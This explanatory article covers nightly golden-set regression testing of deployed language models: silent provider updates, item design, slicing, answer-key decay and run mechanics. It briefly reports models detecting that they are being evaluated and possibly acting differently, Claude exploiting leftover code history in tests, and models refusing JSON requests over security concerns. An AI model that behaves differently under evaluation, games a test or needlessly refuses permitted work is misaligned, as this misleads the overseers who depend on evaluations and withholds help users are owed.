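# Scheduled evaluation of deployed language models against golden sets, including hallucination checks

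## What a golden-set evaluation is and why a deployed model's answers change

A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that writes a reply to whatever text it receives. Many companies build products on models they don't own. Their software sends each question to a provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, and gets an answer back. A golden-set evaluation checks whether the answers are still as good as they were when the product launched. The company sends the same questions through the product every night or week, grades the answers and tracks the score over time.

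A golden set is a fixed, versioned collection of test inputs with checked reference answers or grading criteria. Each input, together with its reference answer or criteria, is an item. A run is one complete pass of the golden set through the deployed system. The deployed system is everything that shapes an answer in production: the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the software and hardware that serve it, the system prompt (standing instructions placed before every question), the documents and tools the model can reach, and the settings. The baseline is the stored run or runs with which the company compares later ones. A regression is a real fall in the deployed system's quality relative to the baseline. Scores also move when nobody has changed anything, and this rerun noise is not a regression.

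### One nightly run

Suppose an online shop uses a golden set of 400 items to test an assistant that answers customers' questions about refunds. In one item, a customer's headphones arrived 35 days ago, are still sealed, and the customer wants the money back. The shop gives refunds for 30 days after delivery and store credit for 60, so the reference answer is that the customer can't get a refund but can get store credit until day 60.

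At two in the morning, a scheduling program sends this question through the same system that handles customers' questions. A search component fetches the passages of the refund policy that look relevant. The shop's software puts the system prompt and those passages in front of the question and sends everything to the provider, whose model writes an answer. A grader, which can be an exact-match rule, a program, a person or another language model, then compares the answer with the reference. The answer passes if it offers store credit and explains that the refund window has closed, and fails if it promises a full refund.

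The program does the same for the other 399 items. On the baseline run the assistant got 360 items right, or 90%. Tonight it gets 352, or 88%, and the program adds a point to the chart. It also adds points for each slice, a group of related items such as gift returns or damaged goods, because getting eight fewer items right means something different if seven of them concern gift returns. You can't tell from the overall score alone whether the two-point drop is a regression or noise.

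Both parts of this method are older than language models. The use of reference answers comes from information retrieval, the study of search. In the Cranfield experiments of the 1960s, Cyril Cleverdon fixed a collection of documents and a list of queries, had people judge which documents answered which queries, and scored rival indexing systems against those judgements. Researchers came to call such trusted human labels a gold standard. The practice of rerunning the test comes from software engineering, where a regression test repeats checks that a program used to pass, to catch anything a new change has broken. A rented language model breaks two assumptions of the classic software test: that the program gives the same output for the same input, and that it changes only when its owner changes it.

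### What can change behind an unchanged name

The answer to the headphones question depends on many components, several of which the shop controls. Someone might rewrite the system prompt to sound friendlier, upload a page about gift cards that the search component fetches instead of the refund window, or change the tool that looks up delivery dates. Any of these changes can make a right answer wrong, even if the model stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a public case in which users of the social network X received a version of xAI's assistant Grok with a modified system prompt three times in 2025. The explanations given were rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the third.

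The model name in the shop's request may be a floating alias, a label that the provider moves from one version to another. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` in continuous service over nineteen months while using it for ten documented releases. OpenAI's *Changelog* has five entries between May and October 2026 for releases or updates of `chat-latest`, a name for whatever model ChatGPT currently uses.

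Default settings can also change when an alias switches to a new model. Reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers, defaulted to medium in GPT-5, none in GPT-5.1 and medium again in GPT-5.5. An application that leaves the setting blank gets the new model's default.

On the provider's side, a router determines where the request goes, and safety classifiers determine whether the model may answer it. *LLM regression testing* (Arnob, 2026), an engineering firm's account of its own tests, notes that a request declined by one of Anthropic's classifiers returns a normal response with a refusal code, not an error. Unless the shop's software checks for that code, a stricter filter will look like a worse model on the chart. Filters also differ between sellers of the same model. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies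 content filtering that OpenAI's own API does not.

Changes to the software that runs a model can also change its answers. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by reworking its serving software, and said the weights were unchanged. On 25 September it fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it had released three days earlier, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The model names stayed the same throughout. A shop that took its baseline on 23 September, using a golden set that included customers' photographs of damaged goods, would have stored the scores of a faulty system.

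A host may also quantize a model, storing its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and cost. Hardware adds variation too. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks and found that the probabilities of its next word fragment fluctuated around their averages. They attribute such fluctuations to other customers' requests being processed in the same batch and to successive requests running on different processors.

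Last, the provider can alter the weights themselves.

The best-known study of how deployed models change, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in 2023, compared two openly different versions of ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how often unannounced changes happen. Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes behind model names that customers would expect to keep serving the same model. They queried 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) from ten providers every hour for more than four months, and flagged a change when the probabilities of the first output token, or word fragment, jumped far outside their usual range. They found 37 suspected changes, or roughly one per endpoint every fourteen months. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable because anyone can download the weights. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

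The researchers asked some of the providers to explain. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The 37 therefore remain unconfirmed, and the method cannot distinguish new weights from a new graphics card. A shift in probabilities also doesn't necessarily mean that the model gives a worse answer about headphones, and the only way to find out is to ask it about them.

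### What the providers promise

The usual defence is to request a snapshot, a dated or numbered model version that the provider promises not to change. The three large providers make rather different promises.

Anthropic makes the most specific promise. In *Model IDs and versioning*, it commits to never updating the weights or configuration of an existing model ID and to releasing any new version under a new ID. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, the IDs have carried no date, so they look like aliases that could move to a newer version, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed snapshot. The older short name `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated version. The promise doesn't cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic (the code that picks each next word from the model's probabilities), which Anthropic reserves the right to change. It tells customers that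 if a stable model ID starts to behave differently, "an infrastructure update is the most likely cause."

OpenAI's wording is broader and vaguer than Anthropic's. The *GPT-6 Astra* page says snapshots lock in a version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent," but the only snapshot it lists for that model is the undated name `gpt-6-astra`. Taken literally, this promise covers the serving software too, which Anthropic's does not. It is hard to reconcile with the September image fix, which changed the behaviour of two sibling models under unchanged names. Few customers would have wanted OpenAI to withhold the improvement, but it would still have changed nightly evaluation scores.

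Google makes the weakest promise to keep a model unchanged. Its "latest" aliases switch to each new release after two weeks' notice by email, and Google Cloud's *model versions* guide describes a similar auto-updated alias. Google recommends a "stable" name for production, but says only that stable models "usually don't change." As of July 2026, its example of a stable name was `gemini-3.5-flash`. On 8 October, Google began routing all requests for that name to `gemini-3.6-flash`. It also began routing requests for `gemini-3.7-flash`, then eight weeks old, to `gemini-3.8-flash`.

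The practice seems to be spreading. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, an aggregator's copy of Google's announcements, Google has routed requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` to `gemini-3.8-flash` since 1 December. In one respect this is worse for a customer than a shutdown, because requests still return answers instead of failing, which makes the change easier to miss.

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall examined whether customers can check which model they are getting. Using only public documents and ordinary API access, they scored nine first-party providers (companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and seven hosts that serve other companies' models. All nine providers offer versioned model names, and two publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. None gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model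 answering a request is the one described in the provider's published safety evaluations. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while the API offers `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and nothing public connects the names. One person did the scoring and a co-author audited the evidence, so the finer rankings deserve some caution, but they searched specifically for counterexamples to each finding that no provider met a criterion.

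Of the hosts, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it serves each model. Replicate identifies every deployment by a content hash, a fingerprint computed from the files. This shows that hosts can label deployments much more reliably, although customers still have to trust Replicate to run the files that match the hash.

A reseller's name for a model can be wrong. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes that model names in hosted APIs are claims, not cryptographic attestations. *Forty Questions* (2026) tested 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, by comparing their one-word answers to everyday questions with those of known models. The answers matched the advertised model in 92 cases. One endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was serving Gemma 4, a Google model. The host denied this without addressing the token counts that revealed it, and the endpoint was gone from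 OpenRouter within a week. Another endpoint's answers matched the advertised model with its reasoning switched off.

Hosts may add hidden instructions more often than they swap in a different model. *AgentProv* (2026) compared the input length that nine OpenRouter endpoints reported with the length of the text the testers had sent. Five endpoints reported a longer input than the testers had sent, which suggests that the host had added a system prompt.

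### Scheduled runs, release tests and live traffic

Arnob notes that an unchanged model ID does not guarantee unchanged output. The shop cannot verify from outside that the ID is unchanged, but it has three ways to test whether the output has changed.

A release test checks a change that the shop is about to make. hamel.dev's *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* (2025) describes the usual test as a small set of purpose-built examples, often a hundred or more, that covers core features, past bugs and known edge cases and runs whenever developers change the code. A release test may use the same questions as the golden set, but it runs only when the shop makes a change. If the shop ships nothing in the week of 8 October, no release test runs, and Google's rerouting goes untested.

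Live-traffic scoring grades a sample of real conversations afterwards. It covers questions that nobody thought to put in a test, but they come without reference answers, so the grader, often another language model, has to judge each reply without one. The score also changes with the mix of questions. For example, suppose an assistant handles 95% of ordinary refund questions correctly and 70% of questions about gifts. If gift questions make up a fifth of the traffic in November and two fifths in January, the score falls from 90% to 85%, although the assistant's accuracy on each type of question is unchanged. Similarly, if the questions get easier in the same week that the model gets worse, the score may not show the regression.

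A scheduled run uses the same questions every time, whether or not the shop has changed anything. It is therefore the only one of these tests that can show the deployed system doing worse on identical questions during a week when the shop did nothing, and it can place the change between one night and the next. This works only if the grader has also stayed the same and the drop is larger than the noise. A golden set of 400 items can't test for anything its writers left out, which is why hamel.dev recommends adding examples of any new kind of failure that live monitoring turns up.

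## Choosing and maintaining the questions in a golden set

The best source of questions is the product's own traffic. Suppose the shop logs every request customers make to its refund assistant. It draws 300 of these at random, then adds 60 that the assistant got wrong and 40 about rare situations where a mistake would be serious, such as a customer's new power bank catching fire. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a similar mix in a small, frozen set that covers core workflows and previously observed failures.

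### Collecting the questions

People who pick examples by hand tend to pick the clear ones, and the random draw guards against this. The draw should cover enough of the year to include the weeks after Christmas, when many gifts are returned.

The shop should copy the whole request into the golden set, including the earlier messages, the order record and the spelling mistakes. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* shows why, using a system that judges whether a string in someone's code is a real password or key. The model could focus on a nearby string with a more suspicious name instead of the one it was meant to judge, and GitHub caught this only because its test inputs kept the surrounding code.

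Popular questions appear many times in a random sample. *Golden dataset evaluation*, a guide from the evaluation software maker Langfuse, advises keeping only the hardest one or two of a cluster of near-identical questions, since twenty phrasings of one question would dominate the average. But if one customer in twenty asks where their refund is, that question should carry a twentieth of the weight. The shop can leave duplicates in the 300 sampled items, which should reflect how often customers ask each question, and remove them from the 100 it adds by hand.

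Next, someone has to remove names, addresses and order numbers, preferably before the labellers see anything. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) uses a set of 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users, taken only from text that had been filtered to remove personal data. Removing these details can spoil an item, because an assistant that sees no order number may reasonably ask for one. It's better to substitute an invented order that exists in a test database. The delivery date in the headphones item has to move forward every night so that it stays 35 days in the past. If the date is fixed, the order will be past day 60 within four weeks, and the reference answer will be wrong.

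Examples of past failures come from complaints, support tickets and incident reports. Anthropic's *continuous evals in ci* recommends that the team responsible for each production incident write a test for it and keep that test in the set permanently. *GRAFITE* (Lee, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system for turning everyday complaints into tests. When a user gives an answer a thumbs-down, a subject expert decides whether it reveals a real fault. If it does, the expert finds an existing "issue" that describes the same behaviour, or opens a new one, and writes several tests of varying difficulty for it. Each test has an input, a reference answer where one exists, and grading instructions for a panel of language models. A person can overrule the panel's verdict.

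The published evidence for GRAFITE is mostly a demonstration. Lee and colleagues ran 110 tests, grouped into 20 issues, on four of Meta's Llama models. Llama 3.1 8B passed four of the six reasoning tests and Llama 3.2 3B passed none. They count this as a regression, but the newer model is also much smaller. Eight users rated the system 4.13 out of 5 for tracking regressions and 3.00 for organising issues. These results don't show whether a set built from complaints catches regressions that a random sample would miss.

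Complaints also give a skewed picture of the assistant's errors. A customer it wrongly refuses will probably press thumbs-down, but a customer it wrongly promises a refund will leave happy. To find errors like the wrongly promised refund, someone at the shop has to read a sample of conversations that nobody complained about.

For the 40 high-stakes items, the log may contain only two or three real cases, in which case staff will have to invent the rest. GitHub relied mainly on realistic data and used invented examples to fill the gaps. Langfuse warns that invented examples need the same review as real ones.

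### Writing the reference answers

A reference can be a sample answer or a list of criteria, such as the pass and fail conditions for the headphones question. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) sets the good standard that two experts, working separately, should reach the same verdict on whether an answer passes. It also recommends writing one known correct answer per item and running it through the grader to prove that the item can be passed.

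Some questions have several defensible answers. All four Llama models did badly on GRAFITE's "underspecified" questions, where Lee and colleagues wanted the model to ask for more detail. Llama 4 wrote code that nobody had requested, while Llama 3.3 explained how the user could find the information. Lee and colleagues concede that, depending on the use, some of these replies might be acceptable, and the criteria would then need to change. The shop must likewise decide and record whether the assistant should ask for the date or explain both outcomes when a customer writes that a parcel came "about a month ago".

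A quick way to write a reference answer is to have an expert correct the assistant's own answer, which Langfuse describes as typical. However, a tired reviewer may miss a fluent mistake, and the current model will then score well for repeating it. Another shortcut is to take the answer from business records, but these don't always show what the right answer was. GitHub found that developers close security alerts for many reasons, for example because they have replaced the password or want to unblock their work, so a closed alert doesn't prove a false alarm. Likewise, a support agent may have refunded a customer on day 35 out of kindness, so the refund doesn't prove that the policy allowed it.

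Suppose two staff members each label all 400 items and agree on 372, leaving 28 in dispute. *Human-AI Complementarity* had three trained raters judge every sentence and used the majority verdict. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) kept only conversations on which both evaluators agreed perfectly along three dimensions. Keeping only agreed items gives clean labels but discards many of the hard cases. For a refund assistant, I expect some of the 28 disputes to expose gaps in the policy, such as the lack of a rule on whether the day of delivery counts as day one.

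 The person who owns the policy should settle those disputes and record the reason beside each item.

### Balance, and the test that asked only about primes

A golden set also needs to test each behavior with cases where the model should do it and cases where it shouldn't. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude app, it included questions that call for a search, such as what the weather is, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. If the tests had only the first kind of question, a model that searched every time would get full marks.

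The best-known example of an unbalanced set is in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One task in the first version, from July 2023, had 500 questions of the form "Is 17077 a prime number?", with an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers took this as proof that the model had got worse.

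Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answers "yes" would score 100% and one that always answers "no" would score zero. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June one almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 had switched from "composite" to "prime". In their view, the models' default answer had changed but not their ability, because none of the four snapshots could really do the task.

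Chen and colleagues then revised the paper, adding 500 composite numbers.

| Test set | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 primes (first version) | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| 500 primes and 500 composites (revised version) | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |

Balancing the set between primes and composites cut GPT-4's drop from 95 points to 33. The June snapshot called about 99% of the numbers composite, so its 51.1% is roughly what it would score by always giving the same answer, as the critique implies. The March score is harder to explain as guessing. If that snapshot again got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right. The choice of composites may account for the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew composites at random,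 and more than half of composites drawn that way are even.

Part of the remaining drop came from a change in how the model answered. GPT-4's average reply to these questions shrank from 638 characters to 4, because the June snapshot did not follow the instruction to think step by step. That instruction had raised the March snapshot's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a change in behaviour can break a customer's product even when the model's underlying ability remains. A company running a golden set mostly cares about behaviour, so it would have been right to raise an alarm in June, but not to report a 95-point collapse.

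If the right answer to every item in the shop's set were "no refund", an assistant that refused everybody would score 100%. The set therefore needs many cases where the customer is owed a refund and many where the customer isn't, with a separate score for each group. An update that makes the assistant more generous would raise the first score and lower the second, but might barely change the total.

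### Dividing the set into slices

In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for a useful slice. Its items should resemble one another, and the system should do consistently well or consistently badly on them, so that a few items can represent the rest. Their program builds such slices automatically from the logs of a coding agent, a model that edits and runs software. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks.

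Their results show that an overall score can rise while some slices get worse. When they replaced the agent's model, Devstral Small 2, with Kimi K2 Thinking, the share of tasks solved rose from 56.4% to 63.4%, but 13 of 52 slices got worse. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 raised the total from 71.4% to 76.8%, but 7 of 52 slices got worse. These counts probably overstate how many slices really got worse, because the slices averaged about ten items and any fall counted. The program also favoured slices in which the old version had solved nearly everything or nearly nothing. A slice that starts at 100% can only stay there or fall, so noise alone would push some of them down.

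CASPER also saves money by running one to four items from each slice after a change and using the results to rank the slices by how likely they are to have got worse. Muse and colleagues found that this ranking located the slices that had got worse sooner than a random order did. The method suits coding tasks that are slow and expensive to run, but the shop can afford to ask all 400 of its short questions.

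The shop does better with eight slices of about 50 items than with forty of ten, because one item changes a ten-item slice's score by ten percentage points. It should also fix the slices in advance, following the headings of its refund policy, because someone who tries enough groupings after a low nightly score will eventually find one whose score fell.

### Representative and sensitive sets

Suppose the baseline run breaks down like this:

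| Origin of the items | Items | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of traffic | 300 | 282 | 94% |
| Past failures | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| Rare, high-stakes cases | 40 | 33 | 82.5% |
| All | 400 | 360 | 90% |

Only the 94% estimates how often customers get a right answer. The 90% depends on how many hard items the shop added, so the shop can use it to track changes but shouldn't report it to management as the assistant's accuracy.

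Even a representative sample is wasteful for detecting change. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) argue that items unlikely to flip "add cost, but no signal". An item flips when the grader marks it correct in one run and wrong in another. Suppose tonight 14 of the shop's items went from right to wrong and 6 went from wrong to right, which gives the net loss of eight. The other 380 items got the same grade as before, so they don't help determine whether the 14-to-6 split reflects a regression or bad luck.

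The paired test that Kübler and colleagues propose therefore uses only the items that flip. They show that its power depends on δ × √(N/p), where N is the number of items, p is the share that flip and δ is the drop in accuracy. With all 400 items, p is 5% and δ is 0.02, so the ratio is 0.02 × √(400/0.05), or about 1.79. With only the 20 items that flipped, p is 100% and δ is 8/20, or 0.4, so the ratio is 0.4 × √20, also about 1.79, and the smaller set gives the same evidence with a twentieth of the items.

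Nobody knows beforehand which items will flip, so Kübler and colleagues tried to predict them. They ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark of 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its choice of words. They dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong, then compared the original model with two quantized versions. The trimmed set had 6,807 questions and kept 2,116 of the 2,472 flips for one version and 1,662 of the 1,864 for the other. Trimming therefore removed over 40% of the questions and between 11% and 14% of the flips. They also report dropping 5,604 questions, but that number and 6,807 don't add up to 12,032, so one of the counts must be wrong.

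Langfuse gives the opposite advice, that an item should never be retired just because the application keeps passing it, since the item still proves that the behaviour holds. Anthropic likewise expects a regression set to have a pass rate near 100%. The advice differs because it addresses different kinds of damage. Quantization changes a model's arithmetic slightly, which mostly affects items that were already borderline. But if a refund assistant's search component stops fetching the page on gift cards, items that have passed every night for a year may all fail together, and no number of repeat runs would have marked them as likely to flip.

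It makes sense for the shop to keep some steady items in every slice and use the rest of its budget for borderline ones. It can label each item by origin and keep the random sample intact for estimating quality.

The number of items a golden set needs depends on how it will be used. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 drawn from real failures, because early changes to a product tend to have large effects. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends 50 to 200 for a set that runs on every change, and warns that its own test sets are too small to estimate reliability in production. Langfuse gives a range of 100 to 1,000 for a full regression set.

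### Freezing the set

Once the items are ready, the shop gives the set a version number and stops editing it. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a paper on a system that writes social-media posts, locked its 96 test tasks before running any model and recorded a SHA-256 hash, a short code computed from the contents of a file. The code changes if anyone alters a single character, so a matching hash shows that the questions are the same as before, though not that the answers are right. The paper also excluded the 44 tasks that had been used to find and fix problems.

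Teams should store each score with the version of the golden set that was used. Langfuse creates a new version whenever someone adds, edits or removes an item, but it runs experiments on the latest version unless the user specifies another. A team that forgets to specify the version may compare Monday's score on 400 items with Friday's score on 412.

### How a golden set decays

Answer keys can be wrong even after careful labelling. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous and that others were impossible to reproduce exactly. After the test was fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive program, it scored 95%. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that an item is probably broken if a strong model fails it on every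 one of many attempts. A wrong key is hard to see on a nightly chart because it lowers the score by the same point every night. It does the most harm when the model changes, because a model that starts making the same mistake as the key gains a point.

**Outdated facts** in a golden set cause correct answers to be marked wrong. If the shop extends its refund window from 30 days to 45, the headphones customer is owed a full refund. An assistant that correctly applies the new policy will fail that item and every other item that falls between the two limits. If each item records the policy paragraph its answer depends on, whoever edits that paragraph can find the items to check. Langfuse also suggests dating every item and reviewing those older than six months once a quarter.

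**Leakage** of test questions and answers into training data can let a model do well on the test without doing better on new questions. Public benchmarks are the most exposed. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that the US standards agency now tests models on data it keeps from their developers. The shop's set is private, but each run sends all 400 questions to the provider, and an outside LLM judge receives the reference answers too. Whether any of this can reach a training set depends on the provider's terms. A fixed model snapshot can't learn from it, so the risk arises when the shop moves to a newer model.

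Leaks inside the company are easier to overlook. A developer might paste two golden items into the system prompt as examples, or the search component might index the support tickets the items came from. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the code history left over from earlier attempts. The shop can hold back 50 items from the people who write its prompts. If a new prompt raises scores on the other 350 but not on those 50, it has probably been fitted to the items its writers could see.

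**Saturation** means that the system passes every solvable item, so its score can't show further improvement. Anthropic reports that the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding tests missed the model's gains on longer tasks. A set meant to catch declines is still useful with a score near 100%, as long as a worse system would score lower. Running the set once with a much weaker model can check this. Items that the weaker model also passes may be too easy to reveal a decline.

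Someone has to be responsible for maintaining the golden set. At Anthropic, it worked best to have a dedicated team own the testing software while product teams and subject experts contributed most of the questions.

### Replacing items without breaking the series

Suppose the shop wants to swap 40 stale items for 40 new ones. If it swaps them overnight, nobody can tell whether a change in the next score came from the assistant or from the questions. Instead, it runs the old and new versions of the set side by side for a week on the same deployed system. Since the two versions share 360 items, this takes 440 questions a night instead of 400.

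On an average night, the assistant might get 326 of the 360 shared items right, along with 34 of the 40 old items and 24 of the 40 new ones. It would then score 360 out of 400 (90%) on the old version and 350 (87.5%) on the new one. The system was the same for both, so the 2.5-point difference comes from the questions. The shop starts a new line on the chart with 87.5% as its baseline and uses the 360 shared items for comparisons with earlier months.

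The 2.5-point gap applies only to the system that the shop measured that week, so adding 2.5 points to every later score to keep a single line would be unreliable. If a new model handled all 40 new items well, the gap would close and the correction would inflate the model's score.

A policy change needs different treatment, because the old and new answers are never both right on the same night. The shop has to retire the affected items on the day of the change and rely on the remaining items for continuity. It shouldn't regrade old runs, since the assistant's earlier answers were correct when it gave them. If the answer key was wrong from the start, the shop should correct it and regrade every stored answer, which is a good reason to store answers as well as scores. Langfuse recommends archiving retired items instead of deleting them, so that old runs remain interpretable.

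Adding a question to the set because the assistant failed it can make the assistant seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose the assistant gets a certain question right half the time, and the shop adds it after a night when the assistant got it wrong. The assistant will pass it on about half of the following nights, which will look like an improvement if the baseline counts the original failure. The shop should discard that first result and take the baseline from runs made after the question was added.

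## Running the set on a schedule

The program that runs the shop's test each night is short, and most of its work is record-keeping. It follows these steps:

1. Load a numbered version of the golden set.
2. Send each question to the address that the shop's website uses, with the system prompt and settings that customers get.
3. Repeat each question K times. On ordinary nights the shop uses K = 1.
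4. When no usable answer comes back, follow a rule that the shop wrote down beforehand.
5. Save the raw answer with the time, the model identifier that the provider returned, the prompt version, the passages fetched, the token counts (which determine the bill) and the latency, or how long the answer took.
6. Grade the saved answers and divide the number of passes by the number of questions asked.

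*LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a similar program for sorting customer-support tickets. It also stores an estimated cost for each answer and replaces ticket numbers with hashes to protect privacy. If the connection drops, the program resumes from the last saved answer. The saved times matter here because the system being tested may have changed during the interruption.

With one answer per item, you can't distinguish a question the assistant always gets wrong from one it gets wrong a third of the time. Even a few repeats may not be enough. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 coding prompts on seven Claude models, three to five times each. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, while Sonnet 4.5's output stayed stable. They suspect a silent infrastructure change. Chance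 is at least as good an explanation, since they also saw identical prompts pass every check in one run and fail in another. They can't tell which explanation is right from their records, because they used Claude's website, which doesn't show the exact version or the settings.

All K answers should count towards the score. If the program kept only the best of three answers, an assistant that got a question right half the time would pass it 87.5% of the time, even though a customer gets only one answer.

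### Taking the customers' route

Sending the 400 questions straight to the provider's API is simpler, but it leaves out the search component, the shop's filters and anything else between the customer and the model. GitHub, for example, routes its code-completion requests through a proxy server, which lets it switch models without changing the product. A test that bypassed such a proxy could keep grading the old model after the switch.

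Two routes to one model can also behave differently. Chauvin and colleagues found that on 24 September 2025, requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models for fewer than 16 tokens of output began to fail through the gateway OpenRouter but still worked on OpenAI's own API. A fault may affect only some requests on a route, as when Anthropic misrouted up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in August 2025.

The test program should read the prompt and settings from the production configuration instead of keeping its own copy. If the shop's software leaves reasoning effort blank, the test must leave it blank too, or it won't detect changes to the provider's default. Some teams turn randomness down to get steadier scores, but then they're testing with different settings from the ones customers get.

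It makes sense for the test to differ from the customers' route in two ways. It must not issue real refunds, so any tool that moves money should act on a dummy account. It should also bypass any cache of answers to repeated questions. Otherwise the shop might get Monday's answers every night, and the scores would stay the same even if the model had changed.

The shop will want to label test requests in its logs so that they don't distort its customer statistics, but keep the label out of the text the model reads. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests.

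### Keeping errors and refusals in the count

Suppose 20 of the 400 questions time out one night. They're mostly long conversations, and they include 10 of the 40 that the assistant usually gets wrong. It answers the other 380 as well as usual and gets 350 right. If the program drops the timeouts, the score is 350 out of 380, or 92.1%, which is better than the 90% baseline. If it counts them as failures, the score is 350 out of 400, or 87.5%. Only the second figure accounts for the one customer in twenty who would have got no answer.

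A workable rule is that an item fails if a customer would have hit the same error. If the fault lay in the test itself, such as an expired password for the dummy account, the shop should fix it and rerun the affected items, or discard the whole run if many items were affected. The program should retry exactly as often as the production software does, and never because the answer was bad. It should also report the error count separately, so that staff can tell an outage from a batch of wrong answers.

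Timeouts also distort the latency figures. In Maiorano's runs with GPT-4.1, the slowest 5% of answers normally took at least three or four seconds, but in a few runs they took at least 32 or 33. Maiorano attributes these delays to lost connections, not to the model.

The grader should mark a refusal like any other answer. It passes if the reference answer is to decline and fails if the customer was entitled to help. Some refusals are hard to spot. When Chishti and colleagues asked for data in JSON, a structured text format, three of the Claude models returned an empty JSON object because of security concerns. A check for valid JSON alone would have passed these responses.

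Whole measures can go missing as well as items. Maiorano combines several measures, such as policy compliance and speed, into one weighted score and leaves out any that a run failed to produce. If three equally weighted measures are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, their average is 0.7, but without the third it rises to 0.9. Maiorano therefore lists the missing measures beside the score. One of them, a rating of how relevant the answers were, was missing from every run.

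### When to run it

GitHub runs its tests both when code changes and on a schedule. While adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview to its coding assistant, Copilot, it described more than 4,000 tests. Most run in its CI pipeline, the software that checks code changes before release. In some, the model has to repair one of about 100 code projects that GitHub has deliberately broken. More than 1,000 technical questions test the chat feature. GitHub also tests its production models every day. If the results get worse, staff investigate and sometimes rewrite a prompt to restore quality. GitHub doesn't say how often that happens.

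A team can also start a run whenever the model changes. The three triggers catch different faults, assuming the golden set covers the fault and the drop is large enough to see:

| Fault | Run on code change | Run on model change | Run at 2 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's new prompt muddles gift returns | Yes, before release | No | Yes, that night |
| Someone adds a misleading page to the refund documents | No | No | Yes, that night |
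| The shop chooses a model that is worse with dates | Only if the model's name is in the code | Yes, before release | Yes, that night |
| The provider moves an alias after sending notice | No | Yes, if someone reads the notice | Yes, that night |
| The provider changes its serving software unannounced | No | No | Yes, that night |
| A fault lasts from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. | No | No | No |

The nightly run catches the most kinds of fault, but only after they have reached customers. A fault that starts at a random hour is on average 12 hours old when the next nightly run begins, or three and a half days old if the run is weekly. Tests on code changes are still worth having because they can stop a bad prompt before it affects customers.

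A cheap hourly check can shorten the wait. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their method, which tracks the probabilities of a single output token, to trigger a fuller investigation. At the GPT-4.1 prices they used, an hourly check costs 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions every hour. The method needs an endpoint that returns these probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter did. It also can't detect a misleading page among the refund documents, because such a page doesn't change the model.

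The hour of the run may also affect the score. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, gave GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours for about three months, with the snapshot, prompt and settings fixed. Regular cycles, consistent with daily and weekly rhythms, accounted for about 20% of the variation in its performance. This is one task on one model, so the shop can't assume that its assistant has the same rhythm. But it takes no extra work to start every run at the same hour and compare each Sunday's score with those from other Sundays. An occasional run at midday would show whether the 2 a.m. score is a fair guide to what customers get when the service is busy.

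### What a run costs

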